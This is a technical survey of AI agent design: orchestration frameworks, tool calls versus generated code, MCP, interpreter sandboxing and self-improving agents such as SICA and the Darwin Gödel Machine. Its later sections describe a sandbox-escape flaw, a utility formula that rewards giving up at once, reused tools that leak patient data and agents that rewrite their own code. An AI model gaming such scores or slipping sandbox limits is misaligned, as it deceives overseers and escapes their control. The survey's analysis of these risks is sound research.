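In *Why we built ADK 2.0*, a post about its Agent Development Kit, Google argues for program control using the example of a customer refund. In the first version, an agent has five tools and a prompt that tells it to follow five steps strictly: check the purchase history, check the policy, refund the customer if eligible, send an email and close the ticket. The second version is a graph in which code fetches the history, issues the refund and closes the ticket, while models judge eligibility and handle the email. In Google's test, which used simulated tool responses, the graph used 2,265 tokens instead of 5,152 and took 5.7 seconds instead of 7.2. Google calls these figures illustrative. The post also says an agent might get such a process right 95 times in 100, which is likewise an illustration, not a measurement.

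The code for the graph guarantees less than the post suggests. The graph ensures that the nodes for looking up the policy and sending the email run, but a model makes the tool calls inside them and could skip either one. The routing function checks only whether the model's answer contains the word "true", so "it is not true that this customer is eligible" would trigger a refund. The edges also send rejected customers no email, although the original prompt's instruction to send one makes no exception for them. An advantage of the graph is that all these problems are visible in about 30 lines of code.

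Google acknowledges that fixed graphs become cumbersome when a process has many loops and exceptions. ADK 2.0 therefore also offers "dynamic workflows", in which developers write the order of steps as ordinary Python. However, Klopfenstein and Maddula (2026) warn in *ADK for Go 2.0* that complex orchestration in ad hoc code soon becomes brittle. Graphs can also fail, because a node that joins parallel branches waits for output from all of them, and the whole workflow stops if one branch produces none, according to Google's *Build graph routes for agent workflows*.

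Microsoft's Agent Framework uses a similar graph, in which the nodes, called executors, can be agents or ordinary code. The framework also provides checkpoints. An additional service, which Microsoft (2026) described in May, lets a workflow run for days with its executors on different machines.

CrewAI has a name for each kind of control. Its *Introduction* contrasts Crews, which are groups of collaborating agents, with Flows, which give precise control. In a Flow, the developer marks a function with `@start` to make it an entry point, or with `@listen` to run it after another step. The code still sets the order of the steps, but a reader has to work it out from labels on separate functions.

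OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK provide a ready-made loop. OpenAI offers three levels of control. Developers can call the model directly and write the loop themselves, use the SDK to run the loop inside their own application, or have OpenAI run the Codex harness for them and save its progress. The third option takes the least work and gives developers control over the least loop code. In Anthropic's SDK, developers adjust the loop from outside by setting its limits, permission rules and final checks.

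Most of these frameworks let one agent pass work to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes handoffs, where a specialist agent takes over the conversation, from agents used as tools, where a manager agent calls a specialist for a limited job and writes the final answer. Either way, the model's output triggers the handoff or call, and the developer's code lists the available specialists. If a triage agent can hand off only to a billing agent and a refund agent, a reader can tell from the code that it can't pass the customer to anyone else, but not which customers will reach the refund agent. OpenAI recommends starting with one agent, because splitting too early adds prompts, traces and approval points without necessarily improving the result.

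Some frameworks generate part of this arrangement automatically. Google's *Build collaborative agent teams* shows that a coordinator agent in Google's kit receives one delegation tool for each of its sub-agents. CrewAI's hierarchical process creates a manager agent that allocates the tasks, according to IBM's *What is crewAI?*. These tools and managers affect what happens next but may not appear in the developer's own files.

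Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration* lists arrangements that differ in how much the program controls. In a sequential arrangement, the agents run in a fixed order, and each passes its output to the next. In a group chat, a manager chooses who speaks next. In a "magentic" arrangement, a manager also plans the work and revises the plan during it.

| Framework | Where the developer fixes the order | Where the model can choose | How agents delegate |
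|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Nodes and edges, or ordinary functions | Inside nodes, and through edges that read its output | Nested graphs; parallel workers |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Executors and edges | Inside agents used as executors | Sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat, magentic |
| Google ADK 2.0 | Graph, or ordinary code | Inside agents used as nodes | Coordinator with sub-agents |
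| CrewAI | Flows | Crews | Manager agent in the hierarchical process |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The application around the loop | Each tool call and handoff | Handoffs; agents as tools |
| Claude Agent SDK | Limits, permissions and checks around the loop | Each tool call | Sub-agents that return only a final answer |

Some developers added logging to older ADK agents by replacing certain internal methods. Google's *Welcome to ADK 2.0* warns that the new Python engine silently ignores those replacements. This breaking change is easy to miss when reading an agent's code, because the logging code is still in the file after an upgrade but no longer runs.

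### Eight web pages, two ways

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that whenever a task has a known structure, developers should write that structure as a program. Their example is a task that involves fetching eight web pages, summarising each one and writing a report. With the program in control, it takes a few lines:

```
summaries = []
for url in urls:
    page = fetch(url)
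    summaries.append(model("Summarise this page.", page))
report = model("Write a report.", summaries)
```

The program calls the model nine times, and the model's replies can't change which page comes next. Under model control, the model receives the list of addresses and a tool for fetching pages. After each page, the model's output determines whether the harness fetches another or stops. In Qi and colleagues' illustration, the model fetches page 1 twice, skips page 5 or stops too soon. They don't measure how often real models make these mistakes on the task.

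The number of tokens the model reads can also differ. Suppose each of the eight pages has 5,000 tokens and each summary has 200. The program sends the model 40,000 tokens of pages and 1,600 tokens of summaries. A model that fetches one page per turn rereads all the earlier pages each time, for a total of 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 8), or 180,000 tokens. But if it requests all eight pages in a single reply, as many harnesses allow, it reads them only once and the difference almost disappears.

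The loop guarantees eight attempts to fetch a page, but these may not yield eight useful summaries. If page 5 returns a login screen, this program passes it to the model as if it were the article. A model that chose the next step might detect the problem and search for another copy. A harness could also let the model choose the order of the pages while rejecting any report submitted before the record contains all eight, although Qi and colleagues write that only a written loop can guarantee the repetitions. The check would guarantee that any accepted report came after eight fetches, but not that the agent would complete them.

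Qi and colleagues' design is less rigid than the example suggests. They write that the model "cannot alter the program's execution path", but they also allow a program to branch on the model's answer about which stage should come next. For open-ended jobs, such as exploring code for security flaws, they describe a loop in which the model makes each decision while the program limits the number of steps and checks when to stop. This is very close to an ordinary agent loop with a step limit and a final check. The program controls which paths are available, but the model can still choose among them.

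The design also changes the model's input. Each call receives the full context of the calls that led to it, but only a short summary of calls that have already finished. A parent call keeps a summary for every finished child, so the prompt's length depends on the number of steps as well as on how deeply calls are nested. Qi and colleagues conclude that it depends only on the nesting, which isn't quite right. In the example, the report-writing prompt would still grow with the number of pages, though by 200 tokens per page instead of 5,000.

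The paper contrasts its approach with LangGraph, where the developer declares the nodes and edges before the run and all nodes share one state. In the paper's approach, functions call other functions during the run, and a finished call leaves only its result. This difference is real but narrower than the paper implies, because LangGraph's `Send` can start as many copies of a node as a run needs, each with its own input, and developers can also write LangGraph programs as ordinary functions.

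### Do small errors add up?

The example illustrates a more general argument about long tasks. A model's output is a sample from a probability distribution, so any control decision it makes has some chance of being wrong. Qi and colleagues argue that these chances compound, and that a better model postpones the problem without removing it. They make the argument in words, but a simple calculation illustrates it. If each step is correct with probability *p* and the errors are independent, all *n* steps are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, 50 steps all succeed about 61% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. With a better model, at 99.9% per step, 50 steps all succeed about 95% of the time.

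The formula gives the chance of a flawless run, which can be much lower than the chance of success. Agents often see the results of their mistakes, such as a failed test or a missing-file error, and correct them. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of its steps leave an unrepaired error. The chance of completing 50 steps with no unrepaired errors then rises from 61% to about 90%, though the repairs take extra steps and so increase the cost.

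Repair is far from certain, however. Rombaut cites Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), who examined the records of three coding agents and found that the model's stated reasoning did not match its action in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. These mismatches correlated strongly with failure, and failing runs tended to repeat actions without adapting. An unrepaired mistake also stays in the history, where it can cause errors in later steps.

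Errors are not independent either. Suppose an agent never errs on the easier half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the harder half. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but the agent completes about 68% of its 50-step tasks without an error.

Errors still compound when the program chooses the steps, because the model can also make mistakes within a step. If half of the 1% error rate came from choosing the wrong step and half from doing the right step badly, perfect program control would raise the chance of completing 50 steps without an error from 61% to about 78%. A pipeline can also make an error harder to repair. When Agentless selects the wrong file, the later stages still use that file, whereas an agent in a loop can go back and search again.

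The argument is most convincing for steps that must always happen and that code can carry out, such as visiting every item on a list. It applies much less to tasks where the hard part is working out what the steps should be.

### The result on OSWorld

Qi and colleagues support their argument with a test on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. Their agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a program-controlled loop, completed 86.8% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps. The same model's entry on the public leaderboard scored 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps. The agent's largest gain over that entry was on tasks that involve several applications, where it scored 80.0% against 60.2%. The best competing system scored 80.4% overall.

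The comparison can't show that program control caused the improvement. Qi and colleagues took the competing scores from the leaderboard on June 2, 2026, instead of running the other systems under the same conditions. Their agent may also have had better prompts, better tools or more knowledge of the tasks written into its code. To separate these effects, they would have needed to run the same agent and change only whether the program or the model controlled the loop.

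The scores also cover only the three parts of OSWorld that the agent targets: the Chrome browser, tasks across several applications, and operating-system tasks. The difference in steps is hard to interpret because one pass through a program's loop can include several model calls. A second agent, built to carry out research overnight, has no reported scores.

### The case for letting the model choose

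Even Qi and colleagues accept that the model may be the better choice for exploratory work with no known stages. Bug-fixing is often like this. In the web shop, the agent might reproduce the crash and discover that the fault is in a payment library rather than in `price.py`. A developer can require a test at the end but can't list in advance every file the agent should open. Google likewise calls it impractical to write a workflow that covers every edge case.

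OpenAI has criticised graph-based frameworks on similar grounds, arguing that graphs become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic. LangChain replied that this confuses two questions, because a graph can contain either a fixed sequence or a loop in which the model chooses each step. LangChain is right, but its reply doesn't address the practical complaint, which Google now shares, that complicated fixed routes are hard to write and maintain as graphs.

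Hand-written structure can also stay in an agent after models no longer have the weakness it was meant to correct. In AutoCodeRover, the model describes in ordinary language which search tools to use, and a second model call converts the description into JSON. This can add 15 model calls to a search. No other agent in Rombaut's comparison uses this extra call, in most cases because models can now return structured tool calls directly.

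Results from coding agents support the same conclusion. In results Rombaut cites, Agentless, which uses fixed stages, matched or beat more autonomous agents on SWE-bench with the models of its time. The minimal loop of mini-swe-agent now also scores well on that benchmark with a newer model. Because the models differed, these results can't rank the designs, but they do show that a good score doesn't require fixed stages.

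LangChain expects such loops to be enough mainly where model makers have trained their models on similar work, such as coding or OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It expects workflows to survive in areas such as customer support, where each company has its own procedures and few can train a model on them. LangChain sells tools for building workflows. Its judgement of what models could do is also out of date, because it wrote this when Claude 3.7 and o3 were current.

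Better models reduce the need for code that compensates for their mistakes, such as AutoCodeRover's conversion step, but have less effect on the need for code that enforces a requirement. A shop that must check its refund policy before paying a refund can put the check in code, where an auditor can confirm that it runs before every payment. If the rule were only in the prompt, the auditor would have to search the traces to see whether the model followed it.

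## How the model acts: tool calls and generated code

The model's output needs a form that software can execute, whether the program or the model chooses the next step. Most harnesses use JSON tool calls, each of which names one function. The main alternative is a code action, a short program that the model writes and the harness runs, which can call many functions. The choice affects what a run costs, how often it succeeds, and how much of the agent's plan a person can read before it runs.

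### What a tool call contains

To offer the model a function, a developer writes a definition with a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. According to its *Function calling* guide, OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, so they take up room in the context window and the developer pays for them as input tokens.

*Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai for the network company Cloudflare, explains how a tool call works. The model is trained with special tokens that have no equivalent in ordinary text. One marks the start of a tool call and another marks the end, with the JSON in between. When the closing token appears, the software running the model pauses it until the result is ready. The software then returns the result between another pair of special tokens, which a user can't type.

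In the web shop, a call that looks up an order might contain this:

```
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"id": 4127}}
```

A tool call's narrow format makes it easy to check. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments fit the schema, so if a developer lists three permitted values for an order's status, the model can't supply a fourth. Strict mode can't ensure that the model supplies the right order number. To avoid such errors, OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values the program already has. If the customer has an order open on screen, the program should supply the order number for the refund instead of asking the model for it.

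### One task in both forms

Suppose the shop wants the total value of last week's failed orders added to a support ticket. The model has three functions: `list_orders` returns the order numbers, `get_order` returns one record, and `add_note` adds a note to the ticket. There were 20 orders, and each record is 500 tokens long.

If the model makes one JSON call at a time, the task takes 23 model calls: one to list the orders, 20 to fetch them, one to write the note and one for the closing reply. Counting rereading, the model reads 115,000 tokens of order records. If the model requests all 20 records in one reply, the task takes four model calls and 20,000 tokens of records. In both cases, the model itself picks out the failed orders and adds up their values before it writes the note.

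As a code action, the same task could look like this:

```
total = 0
for order_id in list_orders(week=48):
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if order["status"] == "failed":
        total += order["amount"]
add_note(ticket=311, text=f"Failed orders: ${total}")
print(total)
```

The model writes this program in one call, and in a second call it reads the printed total and replies to the user. The order records never enter its context.

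| | JSON, one call at a time | JSON, records requested together | One program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Order records the model reads, in tokens | 115,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Where the filtering and adding happen | In the model | In the model | In the code |
| What a reviewer can read in advance | The next call | The next batch of calls | The whole program |

Tasks of this length are common in benchmarks. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which the average task needs 45 calls.

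The JSON trace contains every request, every record and the final number, but it may not show how the model got from the records to the number, so a reviewer has to redo the sum. In the program, one line defines a failed order, and anyone can check it before the program runs.

The program also has a weakness that the JSON version lacks. If the shop's software labels these orders `payment_failed`, the program matches none of them, writes "$0" in the ticket and ends without an error. A model that had read the 20 records might have detected the label, but here it receives only the zero. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* therefore tells developers to document exactly what each function returns. OpenAI's guide to its version of code actions, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, recommends a direct call when the form of the result is unpredictable.

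Some code actions leave the important decision out of the code. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks an agent to remove everything over $20 from a shopping cart. The agent's first program prints the cart. The model reads the printout and writes a second program that removes items 401 and 405. Those are the right items, but the model compared the prices with $20 before writing the program, and the comparison appears in the code only as a comment. A reviewer can tell from the second program which items it will remove, but needs the printed cart to check that they are the right ones.

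### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed Python as the general form of action for agents, an approach it called CodeAct. Researchers had already used models to write programs for robots and game characters. In CodeAct, each action is a piece of Python, and the model receives the output or the error message before it writes the next one. Wang and colleagues argued that this should work better because models see large amounts of code in training, and because variables, loops and conditions let one action combine several tools. Agents can also use existing Python packages, whose error messages help them correct their own mistakes.

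"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" reports two experiments on 17 models. In one, the model had to make a single tool call in Python, JSON or plain text, so Python's loops and variables gave it no advantage. For most models, Python still did about as well as the other formats or better, which suggests that familiarity with code helps somewhat by itself.

The other experiment used 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools, with a limit of ten turns. The best model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with Python and 7.7 with text. These results are the source of the often-repeated claim that code actions bring up to 20% higher success (in percentage points) with up to 30% fewer actions.

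Across all 17 models, the evidence was more mixed. Python had the highest success rate for 12, counting two ties, one of them at zero. Claude Instant solved 20.7% of the tasks with Python and 31.7% with JSON. No open-source model solved more than 16% in any format, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

### Fourteen newer models

Model makers have since trained their models heavily on tool calls, which could have removed code's advantage. In August 2026, Patel, Sen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, using 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. In the JSON condition, the model made ordinary tool calls. In the code condition, it received the same functions as Python definitions and wrote one script that called them. A task counted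 as solved only if every required call was present with the right arguments.

Ten models did better with code, one did equally well and three did worse. The largest gains were 10.6 points each, for GPT-5.6 Sol (from 72.2% to 82.8%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (from 73.5% to 84.1%). Most of the other gains were small enough to be due to chance, and Patel and colleagues don't claim significance for any single model.

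The three losses were much larger. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. These models often wrote a backslash and the letter *n*, the usual code for a line break, where the script needed a real one. Python then rejected the whole script, and the model scored zero on the task even if it had chosen the right functions. Because of these three models, the average across all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%). Without them, code would lead by about four points, but leaving out code's worst results after the fact favours code.

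Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on which generation a model belongs to. GPT-5.4-mini doesn't fit that conclusion. It came out in March 2026 and made the newline error, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model released seven months earlier, didn't. The error can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did reasonably well with code in the paper's smaller tests, including one in which most scripts need several lines.

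The smaller tests covered conditions where people often claim code has an advantage. The averages below come from the paper's results for each model.

| Test | Tasks | JSON average | Code average | Models for which code did better, the same, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 10, 1, 3 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 dependent calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 6, 1, 7 |
| 7 to 48 independent calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 3, 10, 1 |
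| 128 function definitions in the prompt | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 4, 2, 8 |

In the main comparison's two standard categories of parallel calls, code did 14.1 points worse than JSON on average, although independent calls should suit code because a loop can make any number of them. Patel and colleagues attribute part of this to the newline error, which is most harmful in longer scripts. In the separate test with 7 to 48 calls, ten models scored 100% with both JSON and code. GPT-5 showed the clearest gain, from 71.9% with JSON to 96.9% with code. With JSON, it began to omit calls when a task required more than 13.

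Some models reach a limit only with much larger batches. Claude Sonnet 5 made every JSON call in batches of up to 70, but its score fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 in JSON, so the limit depends on the model, not on JSON itself. Code became cheaper than JSON at about 26 calls. With fewer calls, the longer instructions for writing scripts cost more than code saved.

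The test of long chains has a basic flaw because its functions return only the arguments they receive. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. In a real program, the first function would return 43.98 and the program would pass that number to the second. In this benchmark, the first function returns the radius, so the model has to calculate the circumference itself. In the published example, it did this by writing `2 * math.pi * 7` in the script. A script that passed the first function's result to the second would fail, even though passing results between calls is the usual reason to chain them in code.

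The test therefore measures whether a model can work out the intermediate value from its own knowledge. It can do this for a circle, but not for a customer's order number, which it has to get from the tool. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to tasks where later calls depend on returned values. They report that code's advantage grows with the length of the chain, up to 18.8 points for chains of 12 or more calls, but at most 17 tasks are that long. They also write that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with code in all the smaller tests, but their results show Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from 88.5% to 73.1% on chains.

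The format may matter less for agents that write software. Patel and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that restricting coding agents to code execution changed their pass rates by less than three points.

### Code and tool calls in robot control

Robot tasks provide the real return values that the benchmark lacks, because each movement can fail and the next one depends on the result. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) compared tool calls with generated code on 700 simulated robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot in both conditions, with the same basic movements and the same limit on model calls. It either requested each operation with a tool call or wrote Python that could combine operations, check the results and retry.

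Success rose from 63.1% with tool calls to 71.7% with code. On the tasks that both agents solved, code reduced the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and input tokens from 788,000 to 276,000. In one recorded example, a single program replaced four model calls. It calculated where to put down a bowl, lowered the robot's arm, and released the bowl. It would have requested a camera image only if the task had remained unfinished.

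The code-writing agent solved 96 tasks that the tool-calling agent failed, and the reverse happened on 36, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In 52 of the 96, the tool-calling agent ran out of model calls. More than half of the 96 may therefore come from code doing more within the same call limit, and a higher limit might shrink the gap.

Si and colleagues changed several things at once. The tool-calling agent received camera images after every movement, while the code agent received only the images it requested. To test whether this difference explained the savings, the researchers let the tool-calling agent request its images on one set of tasks. Its success rate fell from 83.0% to 68.5%, so fewer images alone did not reproduce the benefit.

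On another set of tasks, without learned movement policies, much of the code-writing agent's lead came from operating guides that did not suit the tool-calling agent. The code-writing agent led by 26 points when both agents had guides. When the researchers removed the guides, the tool-calling agent improved from 42.8% to 60.4%, and the lead fell to six points.

### How MCP presents tools to the model

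The main commercial argument for code actions is that agents now have too many tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. A company can offer its service to agents by running an MCP server, which provides a list of tools with their descriptions and schemas. Any agent that supports MCP can connect to the server, even if the agent's developers have never heard of the service.

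Most agents load every tool definition into the prompt at the start. In Anthropic's example, the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* points out that moving data between tools also uses tokens. If a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a sales database, the model reads the transcript as one tool's result and then writes it out as another tool's argument. That can add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes in copying.

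Anthropic describes an alternative in which each MCP tool becomes a function in a file. The agent looks through the folders, reads the definitions it needs and writes code that passes the transcript directly from one function to the other. Anthropic calculates that this could reduce token use in one case from 150,000 to 2,000.

Most of that 98.7% saving comes from loading tool definitions on demand, which doesn't require code actions. Anthropic also offers a search tool that finds definitions as the model needs them and works with ordinary JSON calls. In the company's example, it reduces the prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Code actions save more tokens by keeping intermediate results out of the context. Anthropic measured this effect separately on complex research tasks, where average use fell by 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297.

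Cloudflare's version, Code Mode, converts the tool definitions from MCP servers into typed functions and gives the model a single tool, which runs code. Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only artificial examples of tool calls. Their post includes no measurements, and the averages from Patel and colleagues suggest that any advantage is now small or depends on the model.

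For services with thousands of operations, even a list of typed functions would be too long. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* describes a server with only two tools: `search`, which runs code that looks through the documentation, and `execute`, which runs code that calls the service. Carey's *Code Mode* reports that offering Cloudflare's entire interface this way takes about 1,000 tokens. By March 2026, code mode was on by default in the company's portals for MCP servers, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

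Other developers have adopted code actions more selectively. OpenAI introduced them with GPT-5.6 for limited jobs in which the model doesn't need to make a new judgement between steps. In Hugging Face's *smolagents*, an open-source library of about a thousand lines, the developer can choose between `CodeAgent`, which writes Python, and `ToolCallingAgent`, which writes JSON. According to the project's README on GitLink, code takes 30% fewer steps, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote "up to" 30%. Willison (2025) reports in *Code execution with MCP* that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs did the same job.

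### A readable plan and a powerful interpreter

Carey describes generated code as "a compact plan", which is accurate for the failed orders because anyone who reads the program can see that it will write exactly one note, after checking every order. If the program issued a refund inside the loop, a reviewer could see that it would refund every failed order, but not how many there were, because the program would not yet have fetched that data. With JSON calls, the harness can show a person each refund and its amount. OpenAI therefore recommends direct calls by default for actions that change something or need approval.

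A harness can also check a program's individual calls. In OpenAI's system, the response contains the program's full text and a separate entry for each call the program makes to the developer's functions. The developer's application still runs those functions, and OpenAI advises developers to check the arguments and permissions on every call.

Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a runtime that stops a program when it reaches a call that needs approval. If the user approves, the runtime reruns the program from the beginning. It returns stored results for calls that have already finished, so a completed refund isn't issued twice. This works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order. A program that depends on the current time or a random number may make different calls or change their order, and the runtime then ends it with an error. Cloudflare still labelled the system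 experimental in August 2026.

What a program can do besides make these calls depends on the interpreter, the software that runs it. OpenAI runs generated JavaScript in an isolated environment with no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs. The code can affect outside systems only through functions the developer has enabled. The model could call the same functions in JSON, but a program can call them hundreds of times before the model produces any more output. Cloudflare also blocks network access by default, and it keeps passwords and access keys outside the environment so the generated code can't reveal them.

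Ordinary Python code can open any file and contact any server that its process can reach, whether or not the developer listed a function for that purpose. The bash commands in mini-swe-agent can do the same. Hugging Face warns that code agents give the model much more power over the user's system and that the risk rises accordingly. Its library includes a restricted Python interpreter, but Hugging Face tells developers in the README not to treat it as a security boundary. A flaw in an earlier version let code escape the restrictions, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates its severity 9.9 out of 10.

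Whether an agent makes JSON calls or writes programs affects what a developer has to show in a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. If the agent can make only JSON calls, the developer can use the list of functions and their code to argue that it can't delete the shop's customer database. If the agent writes programs, the developer also needs evidence that the interpreter gives those programs no other way to reach the database.

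## Agent code written by machines

A code action normally runs once and is then kept only in the trace. Some agents save the code they write and run it again on later tasks, so part of their behaviour comes from code that no developer wrote. An agent can save tools or skills for reuse, write another agent's harness, or edit its own. The model's weights stay fixed in all three cases, so any change in behaviour comes from files that people can open, compare and restore, although a long machine-written program can be hard to follow.

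### Saving tools and skills

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied saved tools with a design based on Alita, an agent that builds its own tools. When a task needs a function the agent lacks, the model writes one, and the harness wraps it as an MCP tool and stores it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that the harness compares the next task with the description of every stored tool and retrieves the three closest in meaning. The model's output then determines whether the agent reuses one of them.

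In the web shop, an agent might write a function that removes names and phone numbers from a complaint before forwarding it. A developer can read and test that function before the agent uses it again. But the harness retrieves functions by their descriptions, so it may retrieve this one for tasks it doesn't suit. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent built a similar tool for customer records and later applied it to medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

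Agents also save text. SE-Agent, a coding agent, condenses its past runs into written strategies and adds them to later prompts. AgentNet stores records of past successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can rewrite its skills and the file that contains its core instructions. Liu and colleagues connected OpenClaw agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents stored what they read in six forms: the current context, new notes, log files, Python code, skill files and core instructions, so a developer who reviewed only the skills folder would miss most of it.

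### One agent designing another

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) introduced Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), in which a "meta-agent" writes other agents. The program tests each new agent on a benchmark and stores its design and score in an archive, which the meta-agent consults before writing the next one. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) points out that the meta-agent writes only a single function, in a format made for expressing prompting schemes, and that it never changes itself. Its own programming ability therefore stays the same, even if the archive helps it write better agents.

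### An agent that edits itself

Robeyns and colleagues removed the division between the two agents in SICA, their self-improving coding agent. In each round, the best agent so far studies the archive, picks an improvement and edits the agent's code to produce the next version. The program then tests that version on a set of benchmarks. "Best" means the highest value of

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

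where neither fraction can exceed 1. The program stops an attempt after 300 seconds and halves its value. An agent that solves a task in 120 seconds for $2 earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. But an agent that gives up immediately at almost no cost earns nearly 0.5, about as much as one that solves the task just inside the time limit for $10. A formula like this can reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

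SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. The rise was uneven. SICA scored 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Chance alone can move a score on 50 tasks by more than ten points, and 53% was the highest of 16 measurements, so it may overstate the improvement.

The first version of SICA could change a file only by overwriting the whole file. SICA soon added tools for editing parts of files, and later one for finding where a function is defined. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain came from working faster under the short time limit. In a separate experiment on mathematics and science questions, SICA barely improved. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, a reasoning model that already did well without a harness.

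### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with benchmark tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats six steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive at random. High scores raise an agent's chances and existing offspring lower them, but the chance never falls to zero.
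2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs.
3. It proposes one new feature, written as a programming task.
4. It carries out that task on its own code, which produces a child.
5. The program tests the child on ten tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest children get another 140.
6. The program archives every child that runs and can still edit code, and discards the rest.

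SICA always builds on its best agent, but the Darwin Gödel Machine can return to a weaker one. This mattered in the SWE-bench run, where two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their parents.

The archive also lets the system try the same idea more than once. The starting agent could only replace whole files, and two of its descendants received much the same task of adding finer edits. One wrote a complicated tool whose text mode replaces every match in a file. In the web shop, using it to correct one `total` in `price.py` would change every `total` in the file. The other wrote a tool that replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once, and otherwise returns an error. Many later improvements built on this second tool.

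After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on that benchmark. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot result is more reliable because Zhang and colleagues measured it on the whole benchmark. The same agent had scored 38.0% on the subset that guided the search. When a search keeps the best of many noisy scores, the top score is usually due partly to luck. The SWE-bench score comes from tasks that the search used, so it is probably somewhat too high.

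In one ablation (a rerun with one part removed), the starting agent did all the editing, as the meta-agent does in ADAS. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which supports the claim that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. In the other ablation, the system kept no archive and always edited its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks.

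Zhang and colleagues also moved the finished agents to other models and benchmarks:

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
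| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements aren't tied to one model. The starting agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5, probably because its crude tools held the newer model back. Some of the search's gains therefore came from repairing a deliberately weak harness. Newer models need less of this help, as mini-swe-agent shows. Zhang and colleagues accept that harnesses can now be simpler on current coding benchmarks, but they expect harder work to still require components such as external memory and parallel workflows.

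### Later self-editing agents

Systems developed since the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) have changed how the search works. HGM chooses which agent to develop based on how well all of that agent's descendants have done. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that method but gives the editing agent more evidence. Earlier systems based each change on one run of one task, usually a failure. The new system can also compare an agent's runs on two different tasks, or two agents' runs on the same task. If an agent's bug fix fails in both the web shop and an unrelated program, the cause is more likely to be a general weakness, such as not running the tests.

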